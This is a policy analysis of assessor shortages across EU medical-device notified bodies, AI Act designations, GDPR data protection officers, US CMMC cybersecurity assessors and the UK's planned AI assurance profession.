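The time it takes to get a certificate better shows how slow the system is. For a first certificate covering both a product and its manufacturer's quality system, 51% of bodies that had issued one took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, and 31% took 19 to 24 months. Agreeing on the contract beforehand took less than two months in 65% of cases.

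The work also needs a lot of people. The Austrian National Public Health Institute found that the bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time assessors, including contractors, at the end of 2025. In the year to February 2026 they issued roughly 6,700 certificates under the MDR and the parallel regulation for diagnostic tests, or about 1.4 per assessor. This ratio overstates the work behind each certificate, because assessors also inspect manufacturers that already hold one. But a legislature that considered only the number of new approvals would badly underestimate the staff it needed.

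### The extension of 2023

By March 2023, with fourteen months of the transition left, the bodies had issued fewer than 3,000 certificates. At the pace of the previous five months, they would have reached about 5,600 by the deadline, roughly half the number of applications they had already received. Manufacturers without a new certificate would have had to stop supplying many devices, including some that hospitals relied on.

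That month the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The same law removed a separate deadline for selling off existing stock. The extension was conditional, according to the European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations*. Manufacturers generally had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign a contract by that September to qualify.

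Officials had already blamed limited capacity, which the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022) called "a critical issue". The law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* also attributes the repeated extensions to bottlenecks at notified bodies, but says the extra time did not solve the remaining problems.

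The application deadline changed manufacturers' behaviour. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two surveys. An AI licensing law could also set an early deadline for applying and a later one for holding a licence, so that the regulator would learn how much work it had before that work was due.

### Assessors, applications or the rules themselves

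Slow designation and a shortage of assessors are hard to separate, because a body needs at least one authorised reviewer for each kind of device it wants to certify. But in early 2020, around thirty bodies that already employed assessors were waiting for their applications to be approved. Approving them faster would probably have helped more then than training new people. The Commission wrote in its reform proposal that the very low number of designated bodies created bottlenecks.

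More recent evidence suggests there is no general shortage. At the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 bodies designated under the MDR were taking new clients. Of the 524 reasons bodies gave for refusing applications, only 30 concerned their own lack of resources, compared with 156 for devices outside their designation and 131 for incomplete applications. These figures exclude any manufacturers that a busy body turned away before they applied. There could also be shortages of particular specialists, since a device outside one body's designation may need expertise that few others have.

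Manufacturers account for much of the delay. On average, files spent 58% of the process with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. In an 18-month process, the body would have the file for about seven and a half months, so even if extra assessors halved that time, the whole process would still take more than fourteen months. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 bodies said that most submissions arrived complete.

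The bodies have an interest in blaming their clients, and incomplete files can also be a sign that the rules are too complicated. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules* lists strict requirements, which also apply to existing devices, alongside the bodies' limited capacity. Every device moving from the old rules to the new ones needed a full assessment, not just a check of what had changed. Eglovitch's *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026) cites a consultancy study for the Commission in which more than half of device companies had reduced their product ranges because of the rules' complexity.

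A shortage of designated bodies seems to best explain the delays up to about 2022. Heavy requirements and poor applications explain more of the later delays. The EU made both problems worse by requiring assessors to be designated again and devices to be certified again at the same time. The Medical Device Coordination Group has since encouraged bodies to reuse evidence from earlier assessments where they can, which saves work without training anyone. The American audit regulator similarly saved work by dropping unnecessary procedures.

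### From shortage to layoffs

The bodies responded to the shortage by hiring. Team-NB's director, Françoise Schlemmer, said in an interview that their staff grew by about 10% a year after 2017 and that the number of auditors doubled (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*). Consistent with this, Team-NB's surveys show that its members' employees, including administrators, rose from the equivalent of 2,183 full-time staff in 2017 to 4,684 in 2025. Some of that increase came from more bodies joining the survey.

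Growth was fastest in 2024, after the EU had extended the transition, when the number of in-house assessors rose by 26% and the number of subcontractors by 22%, according to Team-NB (2025). Some assessors were already short of work because manufacturers had suspended applications or were slow to answer questions. In 2025 the bodies cut in-house assessors by 8% and subcontractors by 21%, the first fall in employees in over ten years. Team-NB warned that some bodies might close.

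The change was smaller in the Commission's survey. Between June and December 2025, the number of in-house assessors rose by 4% and the number of external assessors fell by 11%, so the total barely changed. The Commission's survey covers every notified body, while Team-NB's covers 41 and compares whole years. External assessors seem to have lost the most work in both surveys.

The sequence resembles the cobweb cycle in engineering, but a large class of trainees arriving late was not the main cause. Manufacturers had good reasons to wait because governments first moved the deadline and then proposed to weaken the rules. At the end of 2025, 48 of 52 bodies said manufacturers were asking to submit files later than planned, and 20 of them said this affected more than half of their files.

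### The reform of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of both regulations. Certificates would no longer expire, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk, according to Casus Consulting's *MDR/IVDR reform proposal COM(2025)1023* (2026). Where justified, routine audits would be every two years instead of every year, and notified bodies would review fewer technical files. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the proposal aims to reduce uncertainty and get devices to patients faster while keeping safety the highest priority.

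Team-NB objects that the changes together would leave less oversight than the old directives did. Schlemmer concedes that the EU probably made the rules too strict in 2017, but says that the bodies' work costs less than 0.3% of the value of the device market. She acknowledges that this figure excludes manufacturers' own compliance costs. The bodies would also lose income under the reform. She suggests fewer and shorter audits for companies with a good record, which would save assessors' time while keeping more of the checks than the reform would.

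Legislators had not yet voted on the reform in May 2026, and Team-NB expected applications to keep falling until they did. If legislators reject the main cuts, manufacturers may submit their delayed files just after the bodies have let assessors go. Training replacements would take 12 to 18 months.

In May 2026, the Commission published a separate regulation that sets time limits for the bodies. They will have 30 days to review a complete application and sign a contract, 120 days for audits, 90 days for each technical file and 20 days for a decision, as RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies* explains. The limits apply from 25 February 2027, according to BSI's *Annex VII* (2026). Added together, they come to 260 days, or about eight and a half months, far less than most certificates take now. Time that manufacturers spend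 answering questions may not count, though, so the total could still be much longer. The dispute over the FDA's deadlines is a reason to check whether devices that bodies approve just before a limit are less safe.

### AI reviewers and the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies assess some high-risk AI systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, if the product itself needs outside assessment. Among high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, only biometric ones can need a notified body, while developers of others, such as recruitment software, assess their own systems. Notified bodies do not assess frontier models, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models directly through its AI Office.

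It is hard to establish how many bodies member states have designated under the AI Act, but the number willing to be designated looks small. In 2025 a panellist said that only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members were interested, according to RAPS's *Euro Convergence*. Some of the others may have judged the market too small to justify the cost. Team-NB's members received 86 applications for medical devices that use AI or machine learning in 2025, down from 162 the year before.

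Recruitment is also difficult. Sarah Mathew of BSI, a large notified body, told the same panel that "everyone is struggling to get talent" and that machine-learning experts were very expensive. BSI had been building its AI expertise since March 2021. TÜV SÜD, another large body, was hiring software and AI specialists and teaching them about medical devices. In a submission to the Commission, Team-NB (2025) complained that the specialists the AI Act requires were raising costs considerably, and questioned whether the rules on their qualifications needed to be so detailed.

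Assessing medical AI requires expertise in both AI and medical devices. An engineer from a technology company may understand the model but lack the four years in healthcare products or related work that the MDR requires of a product reviewer. A notified body can train such a person or pair them with a device specialist, but pairing uses two people for one file. AI may save assessors some time. Panellists in RAPS's *Euro Convergence* (2026) discussed using it to help with assessments, though the notified body would still be responsible for the accuracy of the results.

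National governments were slow to set up the system for designating notified bodies. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their AI Act authorities, but a week before the deadline some had not formally done so, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported the same delay in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. In an April 2025 position paper, the bodies warned that such delays could leave too few of them when the rules took effect, according to the VPH Institute's summary, *Team-NB published a position paper on European Artificial Intelligence regulation*. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the bodies said in October that a shortage could "massively hinder" the AI Act.

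### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

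This postponement is due more to missing standards than to a shortage of assessors. The regulation attributes it to late standards, specifications and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessment. It does not cite a lack of AI reviewers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also emphasises standards and guidelines. The EU also gave stand-alone systems the longer postponement, sixteen months, even though most of them don't need a notified body.

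Assessors matter more for AI in products. A body cannot obtain a designation without a national authority, however good its staff. Late standards also delay training, because reviewers need to know what they will be checking. At the 2025 RAPS panel, a Commission official hoped the standards would provide the clarity needed for training.

The Omnibus is meant to make better use of existing bodies. Where a product's law allows it, a body can apply once and be assessed once for both that law and the AI Act. Bodies that already assess regulated products may also, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect, so these bodies will still need an AI Act designation.

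In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to remove medical devices from the AI Act's direct requirements, Medical Device Network reported, but the final Omnibus did this only for machinery. Medical devices therefore remain subject to both the AI Act and the medical device rules. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit where a product's own rules already provide equivalent protection. Training a recruit takes 12 to 18 months, so bodies that want new AI reviewers ready for August 2028 must start training them between February and August 2027. Many will have to start before they know exactly what those reviewers will assess.

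## Data protection officers and defence cybersecurity assessors: two occupations created by law

The EU created the job of data protection officer through its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which obliged many organisations to appoint one from May 2018 but let each organisation decide who was qualified. The law did not require a degree or any set amount of experience or training. A reviewer of medical devices in Europe, by contrast, needs a degree, four years of relevant experience and at least a year of training.

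Within about a year of the European deadline, hundreds of thousands of organisations had a data protection officer. The Pentagon set stricter requirements for the outside assessors who check how well defence contractors protect sensitive information. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), assessors need experience in the field and must pass courses, exams and a background check. The Pentagon suspended its requirement for outside assessments four months before it was due to take effect, partly because there were too few assessors.

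### Officers without an entry exam

A data protection officer advises an organisation on privacy law, checks whether it complies and deals with the regulator. The GDPR requires one for public bodies and for organisations whose main activities involve monitoring people on a large scale or handling a lot of sensitive data, such as health records. The officer must have "expert knowledge" of data protection law and practice. Regulators' guidance adds that officers need more expertise when the data are more complex or sensitive, but candidates don't have to pass a test. The officer can be an employee or a contractor, and can serve several organisations.

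The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the largest professional body in the field, tried to forecast how many data protection officers would be needed. In April 2016, the month the EU adopted the law, it estimated that Europe and the United States would need at least 28,000. That November it estimated the worldwide need at 75,000. In May 2019 it estimated that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered an officer.

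The forecasts were for the number of officers, but the later figure is the number of organisations, so comparing them makes the error look larger than it was. In France, about 21,000 officers served about 65,000 organisations at the end of 2019. If the same ratio held across Europe, 500,000 organisations would have had about 160,000 officers, still more than twice the forecast for the whole world. Not all of these officers were new, because Germany had required many companies to have one since the 1970s.

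The low forecast did little harm because an organisation could fill the post in a day by giving the title to an existing employee. If officers had needed four years of training and universities had planned their courses around the IAPP's figure, half the posts could have stayed empty for years.

Many officers came from law or computing, but employers soon began hiring from other fields. In a French labour ministry survey from 2021, nearly half of the officers had a background in some other field, such as administration or quality control, compared with about a third in 2019. Training consisted mostly of short courses and voluntary certificates. France's regulator designed one of these certificates, and candidates for its exam need either two years' experience in data protection or two years in any other work plus 35 hours of training.

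### What regulators found afterwards

Nobody had tested the officers before they started, so regulators had to look for the weak ones later. Twenty-five European regulators questioned organisations and officers about the role in 2023. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board, through which the regulators work together, reported on more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the knowledge they needed, received regular training and took no instructions on how to do their work. But the regulators found officers with too little expertise or too few resources, and some organisations that had not appointed an officer when they should have. The replies probably make officers look better than they are, because few people would tell a regulator that they are not up to their job.

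Luxembourg's regulator began auditing 25 organisations in 2018. Its investigators expected a data protection officer to have at least three years' experience in the field, although the GDPR sets no minimum. Checking experience after appointment, as Luxembourg did, gets people into post quickly, but an organisation may rely on bad advice for years before anyone notices, and the regulator needs its own experts to do the checking.

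Some data protection officers also lacked independence. In 2020, Belgium's regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also headed audit, risk and compliance, and so had to monitor his own departments. Such conflicts are likely wherever employers fill a new post from within. The employee knows the organisation well but often keeps the old job, which takes up time and may involve decisions that the officer is supposed to check.

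### From security work to certified assessor

American defence contractors have had to meet a federal security standard since 2017, but at first they attested to their own compliance, according to Redspin's *From DFARS 7012 to the 2026 Phase 2 Suspension* (2026), a history by a company that sells CMMC assessments. The standard has 110 requirements, divided into 320 points to check. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information fall under CMMC Level 2, and most of them were to need a certificate from an independent assessment firm every three years.

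The people who carry out these assessments qualify in stages. They start as certified professionals, who can work on an assessment but must leave all final decisions to a certified assessor, according to *CMMC Certified Professional (CCP)* in the eCFR, the federal government's online rulebook. *CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)*, also in the eCFR, sets out the requirements for the higher grades.

| Grade | Cybersecurity experience | Audit experience | Other requirements |
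|---|---|---|---|
| Certified professional | None in the federal rule | None in the federal rule | Course, exam and background investigation |
| Certified assessor | 3 years | 1 year | Professional's credential and a recognised security qualification |
| Lead assessor | 5 years | 3 years | 5 years in management and an advanced qualification |

Certified assessors take a further course and exam, according to The Cyber AB (2024), the non-profit body that accredits assessment firms. The Cyber AB lists modest fees for the professional's credential, at $200 for registration and $275 for the exam, though candidates must also pay for the course.

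For someone who already has the required experience, the background investigation is the longest step in qualifying. The Cyber AB (2026) told the Pentagon that it lasts several months and holds up the supply of new assessors. An experienced security auditor can therefore probably qualify in six months to a year. A beginner needs at least three years to become an assessor and at least five to become a lead assessor, even if the years of security, audit and management experience all overlap.

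A firm that wants to assess contractors must first have its own computer systems checked by government inspectors against the same 110 requirements, and some applicants fail. About 80% of the authorised firms are small businesses, and unlike contractors, they cannot bill their preparation costs to a defence contract. Once the Cyber AB authorises a firm, it can start work, but it must meet the international standard for inspection bodies within 27 months, under another part of the eCFR. The firm can therefore earn money while working towards full accreditation, whereas Europe's notified bodies could not accept applications until their designation took effect.

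### Three and a half times as many assessors in 18 months

The Pentagon published the programme's final rule in October 2024, and the table shows how supply grew afterwards. The August 2026 figures are the Cyber AB's own. The earlier ones come from companies that sell CMMC services and follow the Cyber AB's announcements: ISI Defense's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025), CyberSheath (2026), Summit 7's *Monthly Cyber AB Town Hall Recap January*, Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026) and PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* (2026).

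| Date | Assessment firms | Certified assessors | Level 2 certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | 314 | – |
| July 2025 | – | 455 | 269 |
| January 2026 | 88 | – | over 800 |
| February 2026 | – | – | 932 |
| April 2026 | 103 | – | about 1,100 |
| August 2026 | over 110 | over 1,100 | about 2,000 |

The number of assessors doubled about every ten months. In the hypothetical occupation with two years of training and no lateral entry, doubling took seven years. The CMMC workforce grew much faster because nearly every new assessor was a lateral entrant who already knew cybersecurity and auditing, and only had to learn the programme's rules. Lead assessors need more experience, but Summit 7 reported 48 new ones in about a month, a rise of 13%. That implies a total of roughly 420 in January 2026, about enough to lead every team that 1,100 assessors could form.

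### Assessors against contractors

When Kirsten Davies, chief information officer at the Pentagon, suspended the requirement, she complained that "the math just simply doesn't math". More than 100,000 contractors needed an assessment and there were only about 100 assessors, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*. But the 100 were firms, which between them could call on more than 1,000 certified assessors. A better estimate of capacity is

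$$\text{assessments a year} = \frac{\text{assessors}}{\text{team size}} \times \text{assessments per team a year}$$

The rule requires at least three certified assessors for each assessment. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) explains that one leads, one assists and one checks the quality of the work from outside the team. The 1,100 assessors make about 367 groups of three. Contractors received about 900 certificates between April and mid-August 2026, a pace of roughly 2,700 a year, or about seven per group.

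The groups' rate of seven assessments a year may be well below their capacity. Some assessors have other jobs, and many contractors were not ready for an assessment. If an assessment takes a team two weeks, a full-time team could complete about 23 in a 46-week year, and all 367 teams could complete about 8,400.

Demand is harder to estimate, because contractors would have needed certificates only as new contracts required them. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) describes four phases over three years. When the Pentagon issued that rule, it expected about 76,600 contractors to need an outside assessment over seven years. It forecast about 500 certificates in the first year, 2,600 in the second, 8,700 in the third and 16,200 in each of the last four. By January 2026, CyberSheath was citing an estimate of 118,000 contractors in all.

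| Demand | Certificates a year | Needed from each group of three | Needed from each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon forecast, second year | 2,600 | 7 | 5 |
| Pentagon forecast, third year | 8,700 | 24 | 16 |
| Pentagon forecast, fourth to seventh years | 16,200 | 44 | 29 |
| 118,000 contractors, each once in three years | 39,300 | 107 | 72 |

Under the Pentagon's forecast, the assessors could just about have met demand in the year that began in November 2026. Even if demand that year had been 50% higher, in line with the later estimate of the total, each group would have needed to complete only about 11 assessments. The serious shortage would have begun in the third or fourth year, unless the number of assessors kept growing.

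But the forecast may have been too low for the second year. A contractor cannot know which future contracts will require a certificate, so many would have sought one early, and large contractors could have demanded certificates from their suppliers before the Pentagon did. Payam Pourkhomami, who runs a technology company that does not assess contractors, estimated that about 1% of the 100,000 contractors that needed a certificate had one (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). If even a fifth of the rest had wanted one before November, the assessors would have had about 20,000 assessments to do in six months.

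The Cyber AB expected to have enough firms and assessors by the end of 2028. If the number of assessors had kept doubling every ten months, there would have been about 7,700 by then. With each group of three issuing seven certificates a year, they could have issued about 18,000 a year. That would have been enough for the Pentagon's forecast, but less than half of what 118,000 contractors would need. Growth would probably have slowed as the programme ran out of experienced people who wanted the work. The Cyber AB also has reason to be optimistic, because its existence depends on CMMC.

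### Waiting times and prices

In October 2024, before the first official assessment took place, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told contractors in *DoD Publishes Final CMMC Program Rule* (2024) that an assessment might take six to eight months to schedule. A company that applied six months before the November 2026 deadline could therefore have missed it, even if its security met the requirements.

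The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that an outside assessment, with the yearly confirmations that follow it, would cost a small company about $105,000. The Small Business Administration's estimates, as reported by MeriTalk, are much higher, at $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two kinds of business are otherwise similar, the outside assessment accounts for about a third of the cost. Training more assessors might lower that third through competition, but it would not reduce the cost of putting the security measures in place and maintaining them, which the Cyber AB considers the most daunting part.

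### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to begin on 10 November. The department's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), says high costs and bureaucracy were driving innovative companies out of defence work. It does not mention a shortage of assessors, but according to the department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Davies said that day that there were not enough assessors to complete the evaluations by November.

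Stanciuc thinks the ratio of contractors to assessors ended the programme, but the rest of the evidence suggests that cost mattered more. A shortage of assessors alone would have justified a later deadline or a slower phase-in, but the department ordered a review of the whole programme. When Davies summarised the responses to that review in September, her two main findings were problems that more assessors would not have solved: compliance "doesn't equal security", and the programme neglected the machinery in contractors' factories.

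MeriTalk reported that a memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from both existing contracts and current invitations to bid. By late October the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The second phase did not begin on 10 November.

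Until the Pentagon decides what to do next, it relies on contractors' self-assessments and a few assessments by government inspectors. Poireault (2026) reports in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors' scores have reached a record high, but that the contractors doubt the scores are right. Self-assessment was also a problem at the Cyber AB, whose staff were less rigorous in assessing its systems than the outsiders who came later. The organization points out that employees who report a weakness may seem to be admitting to poor work.

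### Training for a rule that keeps moving

The programme had been delayed before the suspension. Its accreditation body announced in September 2020 that it had trained its first provisional assessors, according to PubKGroup's *CMMC Advisory Board*. The following year the Pentagon redesigned the programme, cutting the number of levels from five to three. It then put most of the work on hold from 2022 until well into 2024 while it wrote the regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. Contractors began to receive certificates in early 2025, so the first assessors had waited more than four years to do the work they had trained for.

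The Pentagon planned some of the delay, spacing out the phases partly to allow time for training assessors, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), and it lengthened the first phase from six months to a year. People can use a delay to qualify when officials announce it in advance with a firm end date, but a suspension without an end date gives them a reason to put off qualifying.

An assessor's credential makes the problem worse because it expires after three years. Suppose someone trains at a cost of *c*, and can earn an extra *b* a year once outside assessments are compulsory. If the requirement arrives *d* years late, and there is a probability *p* that it arrives at all, training pays for itself within the credential's first three years only if

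$$p\,b\,(3-d) > c$$

If training costs $15,000 and adds $20,000 a year to earnings, a person who expects no delay should train when the chance that the requirement survives is above 25%. With a two-year delay, the chance must be above 75%. An assessor can renew the credential and earn more later, but somebody who has already lost two years may not want to count on that.

The growth in assessor numbers fits this account. More than four years after the first provisional training, only 314 assessors had been certified. In the 18 months after February 2025, with a final rule in force and a known timetable, almost 800 more qualified. Some of them must have trained earlier and been waiting for the formal process to catch up, so the timetable cannot explain the whole increase.

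Assessors risk less than their employers. Their cybersecurity experience is general training in Becker's sense, so it would remain useful in other jobs if CMMC ended. The firms, by contrast, have spent money on accreditation, secure systems and staff for one programme. The Cyber AB warned in August that the firms and assessors could not survive another long break unless existing certificates kept their value and assessments could continue during it.

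Demand persisted at first. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most contractors still sought a Level 2 certificate or already had one, and cybersecurity spending had hardly changed. Redspin, an assessment company, ran the survey, and the contractors that responded are probably keener on certification than most. Many may also have expected the requirement to return. If it does not, assessment firms could lose staff, as Europe's notified bodies did when manufacturers held back their files.

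### Speed of supply against strictness of the test

A strict entry test can keep the number of assessors low, which gives officials a reason to postpone the requirement. Postponement then discourages the next group of trainees, so assessors remain scarce. The GDPR avoided this because organisations could always find someone to appoint as a data protection officer. The EU gave them two years' notice and kept to its date, but it accepted officers who had too little knowledge or time and left regulators to identify them.

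A government can choose something between those two extremes, because some parts of an entry test, such as the background investigation for CMMC assessors, slow the supply of experts without adding much skill. By July 2025, 939 people had applied to become assessors and only 455 had succeeded. Some of the others may have failed the exam or lacked experience, but the Cyber AB blames the investigations for a bottleneck and wants to let commercial firms do them. It argues that contractors' own employees handle the same sensitive information without such a check. But assessors learn the weaknesses of many contractors, which would make the job attractive to a spy, so a faster check of equal quality would be better than no check.

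The Cyber AB also wants to reduce the minimum team from three assessors to two. A single lead assessor could examine a small contractor with simple systems, and a colleague would check the quality of the work. This would allow 50% more teams without training anyone. Other proposals would reduce the work. When a certified contractor changes its network, assessors could examine only the changes instead of repeating the whole assessment, and could accept evidence from other accredited certificates. AI could also help, as long as a person makes the final decision.

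An experience requirement is harder to drop, but trainees can gain some experience while doing useful work. More than 2,000 certified professionals can already support defence assessors, and firms can work for up to 27 months before full accreditation. An AI audit law could likewise give trainees narrow tasks and firms provisional approval. The United Kingdom's planned credentials for AI auditors are closer to France's certificate for data protection officers, because they would be voluntary.

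Neither case shows how much a strict test improves the work. Nobody has compared data protection officers who passed an exam with similar officers who did not, and a CMMC certificate records only that a contractor met the standard on the day of the assessment. To find out whether assessments prevent attacks, researchers would have to compare breaches at certified contractors with those at similar contractors that had only assessed themselves.

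A data protection officer advises from inside an organisation, which can keep operating while the post is vacant. A CMMC assessor, by contrast, decides whether a company can compete for a contract, so a shortage of assessors quickly produces pressure to drop the requirement. A shortage of people to license AI models would produce even more. CMMC assessors check a fixed list of 320 points and can be recruited from a large cybersecurity workforce. Auditors who must judge whether a frontier developer's safety tests are good enough have no such list, and few people have three years' experience of that work, so the number of such auditors is unlikely to double every ten months.

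## The United Kingdom's plan for an AI assurance profession

The Pentagon set a date for compulsory assessments before it had enough assessors. The British government wants to establish an AI assurance profession first, with agreed skills, a code of ethics and eventually certificates. Britain has no general AI law that would require anyone to hire the profession's members, so people have time to train but must decide whether to do so without knowing how much work there will be.

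### A growing market with few trusted qualifications

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market and estimated that the sector employed 12,500 people. Far fewer people work as independent auditors, because third-party firms make up only a small part of the market. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) puts the number of companies that specialise in AI assurance at about 80.

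The government thinks the AI assurance market could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion in 2035 if barriers to the use of AI come down. If each worker kept producing the same value, the workforce would have to grow by 30% a year to about 230,000 people. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement by Britain's professional body for IT, repeats this forecast. It also quotes an executive at techUK, a trade association for technology companies, who sees potential for sixfold growth in a decade, which would take about 75,000 people on the same assumption. These forecasts differ too much to be of much help in deciding how many training places to fund.

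Assurance firms told the government that they struggled to find people with the full mix of skills, which can include machine learning, law, governance and technical standards. Small firms also had trouble keeping such people. The government's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that Britain's occupational standards, which describe what particular jobs require, already contain the skills that matter for AI audit. But they do not mention AI audit or set out which combination of skills it needs, so newcomers have no clear route into the profession.

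Several organisations sell certificates, but customers cannot easily tell which are good. None of the issuers had accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation service.

### Why the government started with people

The government considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them.

The government thought it was too early for process certification, which would put a quality mark on a method such as a bias audit. Assurance firms often combine several methods to suit a client, and the technical standards for those methods are new or unfinished. People could therefore take a certificate to mean that experts agree when they do not, and certification would make a method harder to change as knowledge improves. The government also pointed to cybersecurity, where certification under one international scheme takes six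 months to a year on average and many firms have decided it costs too much.

Accrediting firms is difficult because their work varies so much that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all, and because UKAS has few standards to check them against. UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers a company's procedures, and someone who audits AI told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of its criteria with either very little effort or an enormous amount.

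The government concluded that certifying people would do the most good in the near term. Firms could show clients that they employed qualified staff, and newcomers could be more confident that a course would lead to a job. Certifying people also seems to depend less on settled methods than the other options do, because a person can learn a new method while keeping the same qualification. The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a general standard of competence with separate specialisms within it. AI auditing would probably come first, because it is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

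The government did not create a regulated profession like dentistry, in which people must register before they can practise. It said that immediately setting up a regulator and a professional standard might be premature. Nobody had settled which jobs the profession would include, what its members should know or how it would overlap with data science, cybersecurity and privacy. If registration had become compulsory in 2025, there would have been no agreed standard for accepting or rejecting applicants.

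### The consortium's first year

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium on 8 June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads the consortium, whose other members include UKAS, the national standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. Its initial term is one year, and BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what it should produce in that time.

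| Area of work | Result due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills | A framework of the skills and knowledge that AI assurance requires |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it |
| Access to information | The information that assessors need from their clients |
| Data standards | Recommendations on standards and on compatibility with other countries' systems |
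| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and on the route to formal recognition |

Since June, techUK has led the consortium's industry advisory group. Its job is to represent the companies that build, buy and use AI, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Employers know which skills they cannot find, so their advice should make the framework more practical. But some of these companies will also be the auditors' clients and may prefer a standard that is cheap to meet.

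BCS also has an interest, since it already registers IT professionals and wants the government to require professional registration for people who work on AI. According to the Engineering Council's *Industry news*, 82% of respondents to a BCS survey wanted registration for IT professionals in high-impact AI roles, but only 50% thought an independent body such as BCS should be responsible for upholding standards. At a conference in September, BCS's deputy president again argued that AI work should become a profession (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*).

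At the end of November, nearly halfway through the consortium's year, techUK's Tess Buckley wrote in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) that delivery of the roadmap was "well underway". She reported that the National Physical Laboratory had launched a centre to improve the measurement of AI systems, while the consortium was still working on the profession. If the skills framework arrives on time, in about June 2027, the consortium can start to design a certificate. Courses and an exam would have to follow, so the scheme is unlikely to produce many certified auditors before 2028.

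### What practitioners say about certification

The fullest evidence on what assessors want comes from Groves and colleagues, of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they interviewed 15 people, including auditors, evaluators of AI models, experts on technical standards and providers of training or certificates. The sample is too small to show how common each opinion is. Some interviewees also had a stake in the answers, and many suggested their own organisation when discussing who should issue certificates.

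The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance requires technical, legal and risk-management knowledge. They doubted that one person could have all three in depth, and preferred teams of specialists. Such teams need people who can turn a legal requirement into a technical test. A small firm may not be able to afford a full team.

Nearly all of them favoured some kind of certification or accreditation, but they saw ways it could fail. One said that some certificates "just look nice" while others reflect real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart. Another pointed out that very experienced people do not need another certificate. If only beginners take the exam, clients may see the certificate as a sign of inexperience. A new scheme therefore has good reason to recruit respected practitioners first.

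Certificates can also go out of date. One interviewee said that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with some independence, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is right, an evaluator who qualified by testing chatbots would have to learn mostly new methods to evaluate agents.

For this reason, Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and law. People could qualify in their own specialism and add others later. Some professions also require members to renew their qualifications. Toxicologists, for example, must renew theirs every five years. To design the tracks, people in the field must first work out which skills every assessor needs and which are specific to a sector, such as finance.

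Groves and colleagues also want governments to fund retraining, and they want standards bodies to write standards for specific uses of AI as well as general ones. Their remaining recommendations are encouraging companies that use AI to seek assurance, showing clients how assurance helps their business, and building a strong ethical culture among assessors.

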